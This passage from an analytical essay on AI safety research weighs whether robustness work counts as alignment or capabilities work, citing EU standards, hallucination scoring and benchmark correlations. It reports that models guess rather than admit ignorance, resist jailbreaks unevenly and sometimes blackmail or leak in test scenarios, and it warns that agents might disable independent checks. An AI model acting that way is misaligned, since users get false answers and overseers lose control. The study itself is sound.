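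Those standards are mostly unfinished. A developer whose system meets an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

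The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics must now comply from 2 December 2027, while AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

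At the end of 2026, Article 15 does not yet require anything of developers, though some companies may already be preparing for it. Once it applies, it will cover only high-risk systems, which probably would not include a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. The Act also excludes AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, the setting where Shah and colleagues thought severe mistakes were most plausible.

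The missing standards illustrate Critch's point about governance demand, which he distinguishes from consumer demand and defines as social and political pressure for technology to have or avoid certain effects on society. Companies can more easily dismiss such a demand as impossible when the technique it requires is ten years away than when it is one year away, so researchers can help by showing in advance that the demand is feasible. Adversarial examples are a hard case, because a regulator who required a complete defence would be asking for something that nobody could provide even for a Go program.

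### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also respond to benchmark scores, which they use to compare and advertise models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess because of how benchmarks are usually scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point.

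Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model guesses on the remaining 40 and, on average, gets 68 right and 32 wrong overall. The second answers "I don't know" to those 40, so it gets 60 right and none wrong. The first model's accuracy score is eight points higher, although most people would rather rely on the second.

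Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer with invented details. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same problem in the four benchmarks it examined. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while an abstention earns nothing.

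More capability will not remove every occasion for guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's early training, in which it learns to predict text, can produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones according to how probable the model finds them. Half of the statements in the sorting test are valid and half are random errors. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, they show that

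rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

A model learns spelling well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, so a model cannot tell a true birthday from a false one unless it has seen the fact often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but that false answers are still avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

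Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with a chance *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when the model's probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than the required confidence, *t*. With a required confidence of 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain.

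They tested the effect of such scoring in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This simple precaution reduced false answers from every model but also reduced accuracy, because some discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers the researchers tried.

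Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a starker result, in which models kept answering as the penalty rose, even on questions where they expressed little confidence. Explicitly instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. So a model's stated confidence can give some indication that it is likely to be wrong without affecting whether it answers.

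Developers can train this ability if they choose to. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method that lets users set the required confidence, and reports that models largely kept their general abilities. Earlier methods used a single fixed penalty during training, so a developer who wanted a more cautious model usually had to train another one.

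A model's size apparently does not determine whether it admits ignorance. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, telling them they could answer "NA" if they did not know a species. Individual models described between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species as if they were real. GPT-5 nano did best, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5, and another small model did worst. This was one narrow task, but it suggests that the way developers train a model matters more here than its general ability.

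Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores give developers a reason to tolerate guessing. They don't show how much of the guessing results from this, and customers who receive false answers give developers a reason to reduce it. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, reported large reductions in factual errors with GPT-5 while the popular benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. This is therefore a limited failure of premise 3. Developers neglected a useful competence partly because they measured the wrong thing, and a scoring rule is easy to change.

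### Mistakes that nobody notices

Dai liked Shah's division into motivation and competence as a way to break up a large problem, but did not think it matched the division between urgent and less urgent work. Two of the problems Dai considered urgent, helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation, mostly require competence. Mistakes on these problems are much harder for a tester to mark as wrong than a made-up birthday.

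Dai compared human values to a machine-learning system that works well in familiar conditions and may fail in new ones. An AI that sincerely tries to improve people's lives might offer them options as hard to resist as a video game far more addictive than today's. In Dai's view, even an AI that is only trying to work out how to make the world better could in effect be searching for adversarial examples against human values. The person is then like the learned judge that overrates one kind of bad answer, and the AI finds that answer because it searches well.

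Persuasion is the clearest case of missing feedback. Suppose a user asks an AI for help with a moral question, and it sincerely offers an argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. The user gives the conversation a high rating. If the developer trains on such ratings, the mistake is rewarded, and the next model will be better at producing convincing arguments, whether or not they are right.

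Christiano gave this problem a lower priority for what he called entirely quantitative reasons. He put the chance that AI would become clearly superhuman within 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that badly motivated AI would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. That is an expected loss of about 6.7% over 20 years, or a third of a percent a year. He also thought the problem looked reasonably tractable.

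He rated work on how values change about ten times lower, partly because people who care about it already have a partial solution. They could let someone reflect in isolation from the pressures of a fast-changing world and later give that person control of their resources. He also thought that most people do not care how their values change, so understanding it better would not help much. This indifference may be a good reason to work on something else, but it also counts against premise 3, since companies have little reason to build protection that hardly anyone wants.

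Dai replied that the number of people already working on each risk matters too. Dai estimated that about 20 researchers worked full-time on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values. Even if the second risk were ten times smaller, it would deserve at least two people. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one. They therefore disagreed less in practice than their risk estimates suggest, and both wanted someone to work on a problem of competence that ordinary development was not solving.

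Christiano's preferred remedy was to improve AI's *relative* ability at philosophy and long-term thinking. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast but philosophy only twice as fast, people face five times as much change for each step in their understanding of how to handle it. He considered two existing research programmes, factored cognition and debate, a reasonable approach. In factored cognition, researchers break a hard question into small parts that people or AI systems can answer separately. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both might help people evaluate arguments too complex for them to follow unaided. Both are also deliberate efforts to develop a particular competence, and such efforts would be unnecessary if premise 3 were true.

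The remedy needs judges who can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Developers will be tempted to use AI judges because human judgement is slow and expensive. But if the AI judge is persuaded by the same errors as people are, a model trained on its verdicts could earn higher scores without making better arguments.

Shah expected a well-meaning AI to be able to help solve hard philosophical problems if its operators wanted to solve them, but he was very pessimistic that it would help if they saw no need. He regarded this as a problem of social coordination more than of AI design. Dai pointed out that an AI that is careful about how it affects people's values may lose out to less careful ones. Competition, which Shah had relied on to make well-meaning AI capable, would then also make it less cautious.

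## Whether robustness research is alignment or capabilities work

The argument for concentrating on motivation implies that safety researchers should study what AI systems are trying to do and leave competence to developers. Robustness research is hard to place on either side, because training a model to withstand attacks could be called alignment, ordinary product development or neither. The label can affect who funds the work, and *Safetywashing* warns that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety when they apply for grants.

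People have classified research as alignment or capabilities work based on definitions of the two terms, the failure the research prevents, its side effects, how closely its results track general ability, and how few people do it. These tests often give different answers for the same project.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Most robustness research falls outside alignment on Christiano's narrow definition, because it makes a system better at something it is already trying to do. MIRI has used "alignment" more broadly, for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it turns out well. This broader definition includes robustness, because running a grid agent turns out badly if it burns out a transmission line, whatever the agent was trying to do.

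Christiano thought the broad definition might include too much. An AI that predicts the world more accurately will also tend to produce better outcomes, so work on prediction would count as alignment, and the term "alignment" would no longer distinguish that work from capabilities. Dai was willing to include some kinds of prediction, those where poor predictions could be catastrophic. The narrow definition avoids this problem, but, as Christiano came to accept, being excluded from it is no reason to think work is less important.

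A participant in another forum discussion suggested using outcomes to distinguish capabilities research from alignment research. On this view, research is capabilities-flavoured if it steers AI towards outcomes that are cognitively harder to achieve, and alignment-flavoured if it steers AI towards better outcomes among those that are equally hard. Teaching the assistant to organise a wedding, not just a shopping trip, would be capabilities work. Getting it to buy oranges instead of apples would be alignment work, since oranges are no harder to buy, although Christiano would call the original error a failure of competence.

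The suggestion is less helpful for robustness, because the difficulty of an outcome depends on how we describe it. If the outcome is that the grid runs today, an agent that avoids a power cut has achieved a better outcome of about the same difficulty. If the outcome is ten years without a power cut, the agent has achieved a much harder one. The same research therefore looks more like alignment work on the first description, because it makes the outcome better, and more like capabilities work on the second, because it makes a harder outcome achievable.

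### How research agendas have classified robustness

Most agendas treat robustness as part of safety, whether or not they call it alignment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, listed robustness to distribution shift among its five problems. It defined the field by its focus on "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, as quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). That definition covers mistakes as well as bad motives.

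*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) treats robustness and alignment as separate areas of safety research, so under its scheme robustness research is neither alignment nor capabilities work. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the division in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards such as attackers and unusual situations, and monitoring research helps people notice hazards. Alignment research makes the AI itself less hazardous, and systemic safety research deals with the surrounding organisations and society.

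Several later documents also take the broad view. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, counts work as safety if it aims to make models perform accurately and consistently in varied real-world conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) groups robustness with safety because many of the same defences serve both, though it notes that robustness is often necessary but not sufficient for safety.

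*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, describes safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure. It calls for faster investment in safety research to keep up with commercially driven growth in capabilities. It also suggests that some safety advances give a company little competitive advantage, so rivals could share them, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. If so, premise 3 is unreliable for those advances, because competition gives no company a strong reason to produce them.

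### Sorting by the failure prevented

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes using "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm and "security" to mean defending against deliberate attacks. Safety calls for methods such as robust testing, while security calls for methods such as modelling an adversary.

Shah and colleagues also sort work by the type of failure it addresses in Google DeepMind's plan, so robustness work appears in several places. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, comes under misuse. "Robust training", which widens the range of training situations so that the model does not behave badly in new ones, comes under misalignment. Better capabilities and shields come under mistakes.

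This is useful for choosing a defence, but a single method can prevent several kinds of failure. Automated adversarial training is one of the plan's techniques for robust training and can also make a model harder to jailbreak. Suppose researchers find 1,000 situations in which an agent does something harmful and retrain it on all of them. In some it misunderstood an instruction, in some it obeyed an attacker, and in others it may have been pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers can fix many of these cases without knowing the agent's motives, but they would need to know them to say how much of their work was alignment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

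### Capability externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika look at whether safety research also makes AI more capable in general, a side effect they call a *capability externality*. They think a smarter model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if its goals are bad or someone misuses it. They therefore argue that safety research should improve safety by more than general progress would have anyway.

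Suppose each extra point of accuracy among existing image classifiers usually comes with two extra points on a test of detecting unfamiliar pictures. One new method raises accuracy by five points and detection by ten, while another raises detection by six and leaves accuracy unchanged. The first method's larger detection gain is what its accuracy gain would predict, so only the second method changes the balance between safety and capability. Taori and colleagues used the same reasoning to define effective robustness.

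Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how any new method affects both safety and capabilities. They give examples of work on one that has large side effects on the other. Pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, makes models more accurate and more robust. Training a model to satisfy users' preferences, which many people regard as safety work, also makes it more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

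They consider the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. They reply that there are already enough neglected problems to study, and that safety researchers can rely on others to produce the capabilities. This seems reasonable as advice about where to work, but it isn't a reason to avoid a method that prevents serious accidents just because the method also improves the product.

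Measuring a method's externality with tests of general ability would also miss an important side effect. A method that makes a coding agent safer but no smarter may persuade companies to use the agent in more places, which increases exposure. Critch's low score for robustness research reflected a similar worry about faster release.

### How "Safetywashing" measured the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test applies to a method, but *Safetywashing*, which they both also worked on, applies a similar test to benchmarks by checking whether more capable models also score better on safety. The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored zero. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination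 of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results and gave scores from −7.56 for the smallest model to 4.85 for the strongest.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

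About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The results for robustness and calibration varied widely:

| Test, oriented so that a higher score is safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Photographs that are naturally hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 98% |
| Language questions written to fool older models (ANLI) | 82% |
| Text with typos, paraphrases and other changes (AdvGLUE) | 66% |
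| A version of AdvGLUE with stronger attacks | 46% |
| Following rules while someone tries to get them broken (RuLES Red Team) | 16% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Pixel changes calculated to fool an image model | −42% |
| Calibration error of chat models | 20% |

More capable models did much better on inputs that were merely difficult. These included the adversarial benchmark AdvGLUE, whose attacks were aimed at language models from several years earlier and may just be slightly awkward text to a newer model. Scores on the ordinary questions it is based on had almost the same correlation with capability as scores on AdvGLUE, at 62%. But more capable models did somewhat worse against jailbreaks. This may be because, as *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) suggests, better models can understand a complicated malicious prompt well enough to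 follow it.

The negative figure for image models, −42%, needs more caution. It comes from a separate group of 63 adversarially trained models, many of them copies of the same network trained against attacks of different strengths. Strong adversarial training often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, so the figure may mostly reflect that trade-off. It doesn't show that a more capable image model is easier to fool.

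The result for calibration depends on how one measures it. If a model is right on a share *a* of the answers to which it gives confidence *c*, its Brier score, a popular measure for which lower is better, averages

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.21, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0 + 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model's Brier score is more than four times better. Among chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure that uses only the first term.

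In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) recommend that safety researchers leave properties highly correlated with capability to capabilities researchers and work on those that greater capability will not fix. This is close to premises 1 and 3, but it divides the work differently. It leaves the usual alignment benchmarks, which measure how much people like a model's answers and have correlations of 62% and 79%, to capabilities researchers, and assigns resistance to jailbreaks to safety researchers. Anyone who used the narrow definition of alignment to decide what to leave to developers would reverse both assignments.

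However, a high correlation doesn't mean that progress will be sufficient, because it is based on rankings, which ignore the size of the differences between models. If five models of increasing capability fail on 30%, 29%, 28%, 27% and 26% of hard cases, the correlation is 100%, yet the best model still fails on about a quarter of them. A commenter asked why the paper included so little about how much scores rise with capability. adamk agreed that if scores barely move, targeted safety work may still achieve much more than general progress would. Even a steep rise in scores would not show whether failures too rare to appear in a benchmark had become less common.

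### Why released models cannot settle the question

Another commenter, shash42, raised a more basic objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually received more safety work. The safety work could therefore explain a correlation between capability and safety.

Suppose a company's first three models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and it gives them one, two and three months of safety training. They resist 20%, 40% and 60% of attacks. Capability and resistance are perfectly correlated, but the data fit equally well whether each point of capability or each month of safety training adds 20 percentage points of resistance. If the company then builds a model with a capability score of 4 and gives it no safety training, the model should resist 80% of attacks if capability caused the gains, and none if safety training did. A low correlation is ambiguous too, because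 giving weaker models more safety training could hide a real benefit of capability.

adamk accepted that the correlations do not show cause and effect, and defended them as a practical starting point. He thought the method worked best for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or from the same family.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured correlation between capability and safety can change with the choice of models. Among 21 models, those with better scores on knowledge tests tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16. For resisting jailbreaks, it rose from +0.08 to +0.34 as the sample grew. Both changes could be due to chance, but they make it risky to classify a field of research from one sample of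 models.

They also compared models from the same developer, which probably have more similar safety training. The average correlations with capability were −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After adjusting for capability, they found that a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. These figures are rough because only a few models from each developer were tested, but they suggest that a developer's choices matter at least as much as general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly found a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models' ability and how far the models avoided harmful behaviour.

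The benchmarks are another source of doubt. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One well-known test of bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. If "robustness" benchmarks also measure different things under one name, a researcher could make the same project look like safety or capabilities work by choosing a different benchmark. Jailbreak tests seem to measure a more consistent property. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed with one another, while many of the other safety tests did not.

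Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. The study of small language models cites earlier controlled experiments in which changing the share of safety-related pretraining data changed the same model's resistance to jailbreaks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models in one family were harder to attack, but that size helped much more against one attack method than another. A different model was most robust after its first stage of instruction training and lost some of that robustness in later stages. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability more than one would expect from greater capability alone.

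Some evidence supports the view that capability progress brings robustness. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 pretrained language models by giving them a few labelled examples of a task, some with deliberately wrong labels. Among models that could do the task at all, larger ones tolerated more wrong labels, and training them to follow instructions did not explain the trend. A developer would get this robustness just by building a bigger model. However, the result concerns bad examples in a prompt, and Howe and colleagues found that size did not reliably help against the attacks they tested on models without safety training.

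### Sorting by neglect

If two fields are equally important and tractable, an extra researcher will usually achieve more in the one with fewer people, whether the work is called alignment or capabilities. Dai applied this reasoning to the corruption of values. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated a dozen safety problems from one to three on importance, neglect and tractability. Adversarial robustness got the top rating for importance but the lowest for neglect. Honesty and aversion to power, which concern motivation, got the top rating for both. These are rough estimates from 2022, but they support the argument's conclusion without assuming that progress will make AI robust.

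How neglected a field is can change over time, and a field with many researchers can still have very few working on an important part of it. For example, many people may be working on robustness in general but very few on failures that would occur once in a hundred million attempts. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves expect problems to be neglected if they involve rare disasters or harm to outsiders.

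### When premise 3 becomes true by definition

Suppose 20% of attacks on a company's model succeed. The company hires 30 people to fix this, and a year later only 2% succeed. If everything a developer does counts as ordinary capability progress, then ordinary progress caused the drop, and premise 3 looks well supported. But if a non-profit had employed the same 30 people for this work, it would count as safety research, and the drop would be evidence against premise 3. Whether the premise is true would then depend on who employs the researchers. Read this way, the premise also gives those 30 people no reason to work on something else, since the failure rate fell only because of their work.

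To avoid circular reasoning, one has to ask what developers would do to make AI more useful if nobody made a special effort on safety. Davies found that the safeguards within a single model were uneven, with a much stronger defence against biological misuse. Commercial demand seems unlikely to explain that stronger defence, because few customers would notice it. The work behind it therefore looks like a special effort, even though a company did it.

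The boundary between alignment and capabilities work moves over time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says the ideal is to find training techniques that "entangle" safety properties with capabilities, so that each more capable model is also safer. If researchers invent such a technique and every developer adopts it, robustness will rise with capability from then on. The researchers could then reasonably move to other problems. But someone who looked only at the later models might conclude that robustness had always come with scale, and that similar research on the next problem was unnecessary.

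The opposite mistake is also possible. *Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities. If "safety" covers only what greater capability does not improve, then it is true by definition that greater capability cannot improve safety. To avoid both circular arguments, one can first choose a specific property, such as the share of planted instructions that an agent obeys, and then ask how it would change if safety researchers did nothing.

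### Five projects

The table applies the tests to five kinds of work. The neglect score for each kind is Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 rating of the most similar problem on their list, where three is the most neglected.

| Project | On the narrow definition | Failures it prevents | Capability externality | Correlation with capability | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Capabilities | Mostly mistakes | Very large | High, since it produces capability | Not rated |
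| Adversarial training | Depends on the failure | Mistakes, misuse, misalignment | Often small | Low for jailbreaks, high for older text attacks | 1 |
| Training models to abstain | Mostly competence | False answers | Small | Low or high, depending on the measure | 1 |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Outside alignment | Anything that looks unusual | Can be small | High unless researchers target it | 2 |
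| Independent checks on actions | Outside alignment | Mistakes, misuse, misalignment | Small for the model itself | Not a property of the model alone | Not rated |

More pretraining is an easy case to judge. It makes models more robust in some ways, but safety researchers have little reason to work on it because developers will do it regardless. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that work on general capabilities is not neglected.

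Adversarial training is the most disputed kind of robustness research. On the narrow definition of alignment, it is competence work when used to train the Go program KataGo against ring-shaped groups of stones, but alignment work when used to train a household robot on cases where it might aim only to make the house look tidy. Its low rating for neglect is also a poor guide to particular attacks, since developers have put much more effort into preventing some kinds of harm than others.

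Training models to abstain does little to advance their general capabilities and can even lower their accuracy scores, as Kalai and colleagues found when they had a model answer twice as a precaution. It therefore counts as safety work by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, even though knowing one's own limits is a competence. It also concerns honesty if a model knows it is guessing and presents the guess as fact. The Brier score mostly measures accuracy, so researchers who used it to track progress could wrongly conclude that ordinary capability progress would solve the problem.

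Hendrycks and Mazeika give detecting unfamiliar inputs as an example of work that improves the balance between safety and capabilities. Detection tends to improve with accuracy in ordinary models, but some methods improve it without making the classifier more accurate. A good detector could warn about a new kind of road closure or about a system that had begun to behave as if it had a new goal, so classifying research by the kind of failure it addresses doesn't clearly place detection under alignment or capabilities.

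Independent checks on actions, such as the shield in Google DeepMind's plan or Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, leave the model's motives and abilities unchanged, so the narrow definition excludes them. They can still stop a harmful action, whether it comes from ignorance, an attacker or a bad motive. A simple delay requires no AI progress. A check that uses a second model may improve as models do, but someone still has to build it, test it together with the system it supervises, and make sure the agent cannot switch it off.
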